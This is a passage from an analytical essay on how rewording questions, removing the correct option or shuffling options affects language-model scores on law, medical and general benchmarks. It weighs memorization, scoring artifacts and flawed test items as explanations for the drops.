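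The team also repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7%. They concluded that the stricter filter did not change the overall pattern, which is true of the weaker models. The share of questions on which the original grade differed from the majority grade across the paraphrases stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the little instability that the strongest models showed on these problems.

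#### Which way the answers moved

Average accuracy never changed by more than 7.3 points, but the grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across wordings. Both percentages come from Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model.

On the factual benchmarks a model can decline to answer, and the team counted a switch between a wrong answer and no answer as a change in grade. Qwen-3 1.7B got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, yet its grade changed on 22% of them, so nearly all of those changes were between wrong answers and no answer. A user would care whether a model answers wrongly or declines to answer, but a switch between the two isn't a loss of correct answers.

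The mathematical benchmarks are simpler because an answer is either right or wrong. Combining the published change in accuracy with the share of changed grades gives the movement in each direction on MATH-500:

| Model | Right on the original, wrong on most wordings | Wrong on the original, right on most wordings | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2% | 0.7% | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0 |
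| GPT-3.5 | 9.7% | 7.6% | −2.1 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 14.0% | 9.3% | −4.7 points |

Faghih and colleagues argue that changes in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, count against memorization as the whole explanation. Memorizing the original text would not explain why a model fails on that text and then succeeds on a paraphrase. GPT-4o gained as many correct answers as it lost, which is consistent with sensitivity to wording. GPT-4.1 mostly lost correct answers, but it started at 94.4% and had little room to improve. It also lost only about six, since the sample had at most 152 questions.

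Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, interpret gains after rewording in the opposite way. In their experiment, one copy of a model passed each of 100 multiple-choice questions to another copy, which answered it. In the baseline, the first copy passed on the question as completely as it could. In the test condition, several copies each deleted some information, rewrote the rest and added noise, and the answering copy received all their versions together. Many models sometimes scored higher on the damaged versions than in the baseline. The team suggests that the scattered fragments reactivated memories of the benchmark.

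This is possible, but a more ordinary explanation is that several damaged versions of a question can supply each other's missing parts, and that seeing more than one wording may help a model understand the question. Song and colleagues expect this benefit to be small, but they did not run the same test on new questions, where memory could not help. Their result shows that a gain after rewording doesn't rule out contamination, though it isn't good evidence of contamination either.

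In medicine, too, average accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports tests of four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. The most stable system, SlideChat, did just as well when the testers removed the image, so its stability was not evidence that it used the image.

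Within the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models changed their answers less often when questions were reworded, and that writing out a long chain of reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, though neither removed the problem. Today's leading models are far more capable than any in the study, so its figures probably overstate the problem for them.

### Right on one wording or on every wording

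Faghih and colleagues also used a stricter and a looser measure of accuracy. The strict measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers the original and all the paraphrases correctly, while the loose one requires just one correct answer among them. They treat the first as a measure of reliable knowledge and the second as a measure of knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. In some cases, the models answered an additional 30% of questions correctly under the loose measure.

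Both measures depend heavily on the number of wordings. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, it will be right on all nine wordings only 39% of the time, and right on at least one almost always. The measures therefore allow a fair comparison between models given the same wordings, but not between studies that used different numbers of paraphrases.

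The looser measure also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, because a model can get one right by luck, which is unlikely when it has to write an answer. A model that guesses at random among four options for each of ten wordings has a 94% chance of getting at least one right.

Both problems affect the results in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026). The IBM team took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, and applied 32 kinds of rewording, which left an average of about 20 usable rewordings per question. They then tested eight open models. On MMLU, the small OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B scored 81.2% on the original questions, 23.4% if it had to be right on every wording, and 97.0% if one correct answer was enough. The much weaker Mistral-7B reached 92.4% on the last measure, a score that repeated guessing alone could produce.

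Thakur and colleagues conclude that strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain, while weak models can gain more than they lose. Much of this follows from how they count. A model that fails exactly one of ten wordings of every question, chosen at random, would score 90% on both the originals and the rewordings. Their method would count 90% of the questions as lost, because the model answered the original correctly but failed a rewording, and only the 10% on which it failed the original as gained. The result is still a useful warning that one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next, but it doesn't measure how far average accuracy falls.

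The comparison between different kinds of rewording is more informative. Changing only the whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. Because every word stays in place, this is close to a pure case of sensitivity to form, at least in models of this size. The most damaging change, breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% of correct answers wrong.

The published example of that change suggests that some of the fall occurred because the rewording altered the question. In the original problem, one book is 5 mm thinner than another. The reworded version, as printed, asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, replied that it had too little information, and the team counted the reply as a failure. If the rewording left out the measurement, Phi-4 was right. A language model had approved every rewording, and the team acknowledges that no human checked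 its decisions. When the team used other models to check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average share of "lost" questions fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%.

Regardless of these details, a test with one paraphrase per question, such as the audit's, will miss most of the instability. A single rewording revealed only 30% of the questions on which a model's correctness could change, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%.

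### How far MMLU scores fall

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is the largest paraphrase study of MMLU and similar benchmarks. The researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each of almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks five times, leaving the answer options unchanged, and tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrases, five stayed about the same and one improved. Across the benchmarks, models changed their answers between wordings on 15% to 30% of questions.

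The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The original scores can therefore still help a buyer judge which of two models is better, but they probably overstate how often either model will be right.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect that contamination caused part of the fall, because more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks than on newer ones. This correlation, across only six benchmarks, was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. They had also not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. As evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they cite the fact that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but this would happen with faulty paraphrases too.

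Consistency can also be misleading, because a model that always chooses the same option is perfectly consistent but useless. Six of the 34 models seemed to do this, averaging 24% with almost identical scores on each benchmark.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of vocabulary and sentence structure separately on 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. The team concluded that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

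The paper's own example points to another cause. In one MMLU question, the test-taker must pick the approach that expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes the wrong option "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms, but it replaced them. A psychology student might still guess the answer, but the question no longer tests whether the student knows the theory's name.

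Rewriting would distort many legal terms in the same way. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in return for the other's promise. If a rewriter replaces it with "thoughtfulness", the correct option becomes nonsense. Part of the 7.7-point fall must come from such changes, so the smaller fall after rearranging sentences is a better guide to how harmless rewording affects accuracy.

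Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, but weak models had fewer points to lose because their scores were already closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Relative to its margin above 25%, GPT-OSS-120b was steadier than the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B. It lost 9.7 points from a score of 86.1%, or 16% of that margin, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 7.0 points from 58.0%, or 21% of its margin.

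The team also used a clinical benchmark in which models write answers about 20 cases and earn up to 50 points for following medical guidelines. The synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points and the rearranged sentences by 0.54, both small losses. This benchmark has no answer options to rewrite, so the rewording could cause fewer problems.

### New questions as a control

The most direct test of memorization is to reword questions that the models have not seen and compare the falls. *MMLU-CF* comes close. Its developers at Microsoft gathered 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites and selected 20,000. They had GPT-4o rephrase them, then shuffled the answer options and sometimes replaced one with "None of the other choices". They also applied each of these steps to the original MMLU, which allows a comparison of the rephrasing alone:

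| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original to rephrased | 88.0% to 86.1% | 71.4% to 68.5% | 68.1% to 66.3% |
| New questions, original to rephrased | 79.8% to 78.6% | 65.3% to 63.1% | 63.8% to 62.3% |
| Extra fall on MMLU | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

The developers take the larger falls on MMLU as confirmation of contamination. Contamination would produce a difference in this direction, but most of each fall also occurs on the new questions, where memorization should have little effect. The extra falls on MMLU are small enough to be chance if rephrasing flips a tenth of the answers. The new questions are an imperfect control because they came from public websites, and some may also have been in the training data.

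The same figures help to explain GPT-4o's much larger gap of 14.6 points between MMLU and the finished MMLU-CF. Rephrasing accounts for 1.2 points and changes to the options for 5.2. The other 8.2 were there before any rewording and could reflect less familiar questions or harder ones. The developers deliberately chose harder questions. They centered their selection on level 6 of GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, which run from 0 to 9, while nearly a third of MMLU is rated below level 4.

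Differences in how far models fall are better evidence of contamination, because harder questions should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts. Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B scored almost the same on MMLU, 82.3% and 82.0%, but on MMLU-CF Qwen2 fell by 18.6 points and Llama-3 by 13.1. Greater exposure to the MMLU questions is one plausible reason for Qwen2's larger fall, though the two models may also have different strengths.

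### What memorization can do

Memorizing test questions can raise a model's scores substantially, even though the extra falls in MMLU-CF were small. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on ordinary examples alone. If rewording removed the whole benefit, accuracy would fall by about 11 percentage points.

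Rewording may not remove the effect of contamination, however. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on paraphrased MMLU questions in 2023 also scored far higher on the originals. Even training on Chinese translations of the full questions and options raised Llama 2 7B from 45.3% to 74.3%. The model had learned answers that it could use across wordings and even languages. A model contaminated in this way could do well on both the original and a paraphrase, so contamination may still have raised a score that stays high after paraphrasing.

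This also happens outside deliberate experiments. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained many questions with the same meaning as benchmark items, although its developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. In controlled training runs, such near-copies raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a reasoning benchmark but not on a control benchmark. A paraphrase test could miss this kind of contamination entirely.

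Contamination is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on modified versions of 89 programming tasks. The modifications changed the requirements or the starting code, so they may have made the tasks harder, and the falls are not comparable with those from a paraphrase.

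A fall in accuracy alone can't identify its cause. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found falls of 6 to 10 points when two small models answered paraphrased school science questions. The study offers memorization and dependence on wording as explanations, but manual inspection also found paraphrases with added or missing information, which could also explain the falls.

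### Falls that come from the scoring

Measured accuracy may also fall because the scoring program fails to recognize an equally good answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises this way. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions, which varied the wording of the request and the format of the answer, such as whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers. They then compared rigid scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct.

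The two scoring methods sometimes gave very different results. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the instructions. When a language model judged the answers, accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the language model's judgments. Rigid scoring also gave steady results on mathematical problems, where the scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions.

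This is a serious objection to any study that relies on a simple program to extract answers, including the audit, where DeepSeek-R1's implausibly low score may have the same cause. But it does not explain the paraphrase results, because Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions, and Faghih and colleagues, who changed the questions, used four language models to grade the factual answers. Even in Hua and colleagues' own human-graded sample, where average accuracy was steady, only 73% of questions received the same grade under all 12 sets of instructions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%.

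### Self-paraphrasing

A model that can answer one wording of a question but not another may do better when shown several wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested this with seven models on a subset of SimpleQA, using a method they call self-paraphrasing. The model writes several paraphrases of the question, then uses them as context to give a single final answer.

Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but the gains were small. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8%. The method's main effect on GPT-3.5 was that it declined to answer far less often. Its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%.

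GPT-4o was the only model to give fewer correct answers, down from 20.9% to 18.4%. But its wrong answers also fell, from 25.5% to 18.9%, so the answers it gave were more often right (49% compared with 45%). For legal or medical advice, where a confident error can be worse than no answer, GPT-4o's result may be the better one. Self-paraphrasing is easy to try, but these results don't support relying on it to correct errors.

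### What the large studies can say about law and ethics

Few of these experiments isolate law or ethics. Faghih and colleagues used general facts and mathematics. Lunardi, Kostić, Thakur and their colleagues all used MMLU but reported its 57 subjects together. The prediction about human test-takers is also largely untested. The annotators in Faghih and colleagues' study judged whether two questions matched, but didn't answer both under exam conditions.

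The overall MMLU results put a rough limit on how far accuracy could have fallen in Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, which make up about 17% of the test questions. In the *MMLU-CF* experiment, rephrasing the whole benchmark lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points. Even if the entire loss came from those two subjects, their accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points on average, and it could have fallen further only if other subjects improved. The same calculation gives about 10 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 17 for GPT-3.5. An ordinary paraphrase is therefore unlikely to cause a fall of nearly 20 points in both subjects, at least in these models. The audit's figure comes from indirect reference, which is a harsher change and more likely to damage a question.

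*MMLU-CF* also gives separate scores for law. After the questions were reworded and their options changed, GPT-4o answered 81.5% of the law questions correctly, compared with 73.4% across all subjects. Llama-3.3-70B, also in the audit, scored 73.6% on law. These questions may be easier than the bar exam stories in MMLU, and the developers don't report law scores from before the changes. Still, the results suggest that such models can answer legal questions in unfamiliar wording. There is no comparable score for ethics.

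## Experiments that change the answer options in law and medical exams

The paraphrase experiments mostly reworded the question and left the answer options alone. Other researchers have kept the question and changed the options, to test how well models answer when they can't rely on a remembered or familiar-looking option. In the constructed question about Anna's house, the right option was "No, because a contract to sell land needs a signed writing." A tester can replace it with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right answer. The model has to work out that the other three options are wrong.

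### Removing the right answer from MedQA questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68.

| Model | Original | Right answer removed | Fall in points (95% interval) |
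|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 (17.6 to 39.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 (24.3 to 47.3) |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 (28.4 to 51.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) |

The figures above come from the paper's results table, where the counts add up, and they match The Decoder's report, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The paper's running text gives different falls for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The limits of the intervals are all whole numbers of 74ths (2.7% is 2 out of 74), which can't happen with 68 questions, so the intervals seem to come from a slightly different set. They are still a rough guide, and the four largest falls are far too big to be due to chance.

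The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. R1 scored 92.6% on the original questions, which is another reason to doubt the March 2026 audit, in which it scored 29%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, so a fall suggests pattern matching. They add that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where novel presentations are common. But the changed questions give patients the same symptoms and test results as before and change only the list of answers, so they do not contain novel presentations.

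### Why rejecting every option is a different task

Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. If the tester deletes the best option, the second best may become a reasonable answer, and "none" may be wrong. This probably explains many of the 32 questions that failed the clinician's check. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) treats the same substitution on MedQA as effectively 100% valid, although removing the original answer by a fixed rule doesn't guarantee that every remaining option is wrong. If a set had the same share of unsuitable questions as the original 100, a perfect test-taker who chose the best remaining option on those questions would lose 32 points.

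Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, looked for such cases in MMLU. One question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. The team had GPT-4o judge which questions suited the change. On average, 57% did in humanities subjects, which include law, and 55% did in the group that includes clinical medicine. The team left out Moral Scenarios as too subjective, so this method is of little use for the ethics questions in the audit.

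Even on the suitable questions, the average accuracy of 28 models fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. Two further experiments by Tam and colleagues suggest that much of this fall happens because the models tend to avoid "none" as an answer.

In the first, they trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on examples that included "none" options. Its accuracy when "none" was correct doubled, from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). The training made the model more likely to choose "none" but apparently taught it little about the subjects. The model sometimes chose "none" too often, and its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none" was a wrong option.

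In the second, they changed only the wording of the new option. GPT-4o-mini was right 37.6% of the time when the option was "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it was a statement that none of the options were correct. Llama 3 8B's accuracy ranged from 13.4% to 32.3% across four phrasings. The size of the fall therefore depends partly on how the tester words the replacement.

Models may have learned this tendency from real exams, where "none of the above" is often a filler option. The title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, gives a related explanation. A model that picks the least bad option will do well on ordinary questions without checking whether that option is good enough. It will fail when the right answer is missing, even if it knows the subject.

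#### What happens when people take such a test

None of the studies that removed the right answer from law or medical questions gave the changed questions to people as an exam. The nearest comparison is a 2014 education experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. A student who half remembers an answer can often recognize it in a list, and loses that help when it isn't there.

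The students lost 19.6 points, or 32% of their correct answers. The 28 models lost 53% on average, but DeepSeek-V3 lost only 28%. Among the models that Bedi and colleagues tested, R1 lost 10% of its correct answers, o3-mini 17% and Claude 30%, while Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama lost between 37% and 47%. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but it undermines the premise that anyone who reasons should score the same on both versions. The models that lost much more than the students may still have a real weakness.

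#### Memorized questions explain only part of the fall

To see how much memorization contributes to the fall, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, compared MMLU with a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. These losses are relative, so a fall from 80% to 40% is a loss of 50%. The larger loss on MMLU could be due to contamination or to other differences between the exams, but most of the loss also occurred on the private exam.

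Sánchez Salido and colleagues also report larger falls in each exam's original language than in translation, and interpret this as another sign of contamination. But their averages show slightly larger falls in translation. MMLU accuracy fell by 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, while accuracy on the Spanish exam fell by 49.8% in the original and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to support either conclusion.

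The private exam can't rule out looser pattern matching, such as a learned association between painful urination and the word *Chlamydia*. Doctors rely on such associations too, and this one is useful as long as the model also detects when the rest of the case doesn't fit.

The ability to reject every option matters in practice. A client may ask whether to sue for negligence or breach of contract when neither claim would succeed, and a patient may ask which of two drugs to take when both would be dangerous. A model answering these questions can reject both options in its own words, so a test that offers "none" as a fourth option measures this ability only indirectly.

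### Polish medical exams

In a much larger test, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and changed about two thirds of them. The best of the 21 models they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones.

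Those figures average the results of three changes. In one, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right option. The other two require the model to list every correct statement or every correct answer, and one mistake makes the whole reply wrong. With the first change alone, Qwen3.5-122B lost between 29 and 38 points, depending on the exam. On the Polish final exam for medical graduates, it fell from 88.3% to 52.8%.

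Llama-3.3-70B did far worse, falling from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English version of that exam, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. In the MedQA experiment, the same model started from a similar level and fell to 42.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that Bedi and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, while the Polish test restricted replies to a letter. Checking three or four options in turn is hard without writing out the steps. The Polish team also selected questions with a text-matching program and describes no expert check that "none" was right, so some of the loss may come from unsuitable questions.

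One small medical model, MediPhi, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish graduate exam when "none" became the right answer, but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to an excessive preference for "none" in Polish. The gain doesn't show that removing the right answer improved MediPhi's medical reasoning, and a fall in another model's score needs to be interpreted with the same caution.

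The team found little evidence of contamination. Models should have seen less of the 2026 exams than of the 2015 exams, but their results on a quiz designed to detect familiarity with the questions were not clearly lower for 2026.

They also removed the options from some questions, which avoids the problem with "none" and is closer to how people use a chatbot. Qwen3.5-122B again did best, averaging 63.1% across the exams. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these answers, and its agreement with medical experts was substantial (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Some disputed answers addressed a reasonable reading of the question that the examiners had not intended, or were right but less specific than the answer key, so scores on open questions can also understate what a model knows.

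### Shuffling the options

Changing the order of the options is a milder test, because the right answer is still among them. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams. They shuffled the options at random, moved them all by one or two places, or swapped only the wrong ones. On average, MedGemma changed its answer on 59.1% of the questions. In one example, it chose B before and after the shuffle, although B had become a different answer.

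Accuracy fell by 8.9 points when only the wrong options changed places, and by up to 27.4 points when all the options moved. The larger fall is hard to believe because it would take MedGemma from 47.6% to about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A separate test in the same paper used 1,000 questions, each with its options in four different orders. The answer letters were converted back to the original options and combined by majority vote. Average accuracy was 45.1%, and answers across the four orders agreed 70% of the time. An error in matching letters to the moved options could have exaggerated the falls in the first test, and the raw predictions would show whether it did.

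Part of the instability also came from how the model gave its answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used MedGemma's most probable answer letter instead of a written reply, accuracy rose to 51.8% and the model's preference for particular letters nearly disappeared. Shuffling the options is a concern for small models like this one, but the 59.1% figure is a poor estimate for larger ones.

### Law compared with medicine

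*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between law and medicine. It pairs three law subjects from MMLU with three medical ones: Professional Law with Professional Medicine, Jurisprudence with Clinical Knowledge, and International Law with Anatomy. It changes the question format in six ways and gives detailed results for two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

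Four of the changes had small effects. The team replaced the letters with Roman numerals, removed the labels, always put the right answer last, or asked for the three wrong options instead of the right one. Average accuracy in law or medicine never fell by more than 6.4 points, and in a few cases it rose slightly. The other two changes, replacing the right option with "None of the provided options is correct" and deleting the question, did much more damage:

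| Subject | Gemini: original | Right answer removed | Question removed | GPT-OSS: original | Right answer removed | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Law | 82.1% | 37.6% | 54.6% | 66.9% | 38.1% | 45.9% |
| Jurisprudence | 89.8% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 48.1% | 57.4% |
| International Law | 90.1% | 58.4% | 84.3% | 83.5% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| **Law average** | 87.3% | 51.8% | 65.4% | 77.6% | 46.4% | 59.8% |
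| Professional Medicine | 94.9% | 71.7% | 47.2% | 95.7% | 80.3% | 40.2% |
| Clinical Knowledge | 90.7% | 54.9% | 57.5% | 86.5% | 65.3% | 53.4% |
| Anatomy | 89.6% | 61.6% | 52.0% | 88.0% | 66.4% | 51.2% |
| **Medicine average** | 91.7% | 62.7% | 52.2% | 90.1% | 70.7% | 48.3% |

Removing the right answer lowered the two models' accuracy by 35.5 and 31.2 points in law, compared with 29.0 and 19.4 in medicine. Accuracy fell more in law in five of the six matched comparisons. In the exception, Gemini lost 35.8 points in Clinical Knowledge and 30.5 in Jurisprudence. Gemini also had the widest gap, losing 44.5 points in professional law and 23.2 in professional medicine.

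#### Answering without the question

On average, both models did better in law when given only the answer options than when given the question with the right answer missing from the options. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that patterns in the options inflate scores on legal benchmarks, and that models have learned the conventions of bar exam questions instead of legal doctrine.

The options in a law question can contain a lot of law, however. Without the story about Anna and Ben, the four options still include "because a spoken promise is always binding", which is false, and "because a contract to sell land needs a signed writing", which states a real rule. A law student could pick the right one without reading the story. The options in the MedQA question about painful urination were four diseases, and nobody could choose between them without knowing about the patient. This difference could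 explain why deleting the question lowered Gemini's score by 47.7 points in Professional Medicine but only 5.8 in International Law. A high score without the question is a good reason to doubt that the exam tests applying law to facts, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks legal knowledge.

Medical exam questions also contain clues to their answers. Gemini scored slightly higher in Clinical Knowledge without the question than without the right option, as it did in two of the three law subjects. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report that some models scored above 50% when the medical questions were hidden. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues designed a cleaner test of exam technique by writing textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex. No model could have learned facts about it from real medicine,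 so a score above chance without the textbook has to come from clues in the questions or from general reasoning.

#### Whether law is more fragile

The comparison doesn't show that models are more fragile in law than in medicine. Legal options often pair an outcome with a reason, so removing the right one is more likely to leave a faulty question. If option C disappears from the question about Anna's house, option D still has the right outcome, that Ben can't force the sale, but gives a bad reason for it. A model that correctly predicts that Ben will lose may therefore choose D. Molfetta and colleagues describe no expert check of the changed questions, so faulty items could account for some of the gap. Tam and colleagues' suitability ratings were similar for the two broad subject groups, but those groups include many subjects besides law and medicine.

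The two models also had a small reasoning budget, and the MedQA results suggest that more reasoning reduces the loss. GPT-4o's above-average law score on *MMLU-CF* is also evidence against a special weakness in law. A fair comparison would require lawyers and doctors to screen the changed questions in their own fields, and then other lawyers and doctors to take the same test as the models.

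## Experiments that rewrite questions the way clients and patients ask them

Clients and patients rarely ask tidy questions. In the constructed dispute over Anna's house, Ben might write:

*Im so stressed i cant sleep. Me and my wife looked after Anna for years, drove her to the hospital and everything, and she said we could have the house for 300 grand. We shook on it and I told my kids. She even texted me yes 300k for 12 Elm St its yours. Now her son has turned up from Florida and shes backing out. A promise is a promise so she has to sell right?*

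The message contains typos, emotion, irrelevant details and the answer Ben hopes for. The most important fact, Anna's text message, appears in the middle, and Ben doesn't seem to know it matters. Some US courts would accept a text as the signed writing that a sale of land needs, so a lawyer would ask to see it. If Ben hadn't mentioned it, his case would look hopeless.

### What laypeople put in and leave out

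In medicine, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compares patients' questions with those in licensing exams. Patients' questions are often short, open-ended and in everyday words. They lack clinical context that exam questions provide in full and that a doctor would have to get by taking a history.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) makes a similar point about law. It distinguishes legal reasoning, or applying rules to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes finding the relevant facts in a client's story. Legal benchmarks use facts that a lawyer has already sorted, so their scores measure how well a model does under the best conditions. Many people have no lawyer to do the sorting. According to figures the paper cites, at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases between 2000 and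 2019, and the same is true of about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year.

*Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022) compared how laypeople and lawyers explained the same dispute in a mock online court. Retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The laypeople's claims were weaker overall and less likely to report the legally important details. When laypeople included such a detail, they sometimes gave no clear reason for it. However, some laypeople wrote excellent claims, and some lawyers wrote claims so complicated that they would have cost too much to pursue.

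Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured what people leave out when they describe a case to a legal assistant. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of 50 Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. They then wrote to the assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Legal experts had marked as key the facts that bore on the two main points of dispute in each case. The students without legal training included 68.1% of these facts and the law students 86.6%, in messages of similar length. At least one key fact was missing from 44% of the lay messages and 21% of the law students' messages.

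Real clients know their own disputes much better than someone who has read about them for two minutes. But they may hold back facts that embarrass them or weaken their case, so their omission rate could be higher or lower than 44%.

*LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyzes questions that people typed into a legal aid tool running on GPT-4. Fewer than 30% of the questions contained facts, while more than 35% sought advice or an opinion, so at least one in twenty sought advice or an opinion without giving any facts. Other users gave more detail than a human lawyer would probably have needed. Nearly 65% of the questions asked only for information about the law, such as what an easement is. The paraphrase experiments with short factual questions are a better guide to those requests than experiments that reword bar exam stories.

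These differences call for two kinds of test, because adding typos, slang or a story about the children leaves the right answer unchanged, while removing a decisive fact may change it. A good adviser who lacked that fact would ask for it, explain how the answer depends on it, or decline to predict the outcome. A tester using the original answer key would mark all three replies wrong.

### Typos and filler in law questions

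Lou and Shin tested changes that are meant to keep all the information. They took 100 English multiple-choice questions, each with four options, from LEXam, a benchmark that Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, answered the originals and several distorted versions:

- **Typos:** a program deleted a letter, swapped two letters or hit a neighboring key once every two, three or four words.
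- **Filler around the question:** 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery came before the question and as many after it, with no line breaks to show where the question began.
- **Filler inside the question:** two scenic sentences separated each sentence of the question, and each answer option, from the next.

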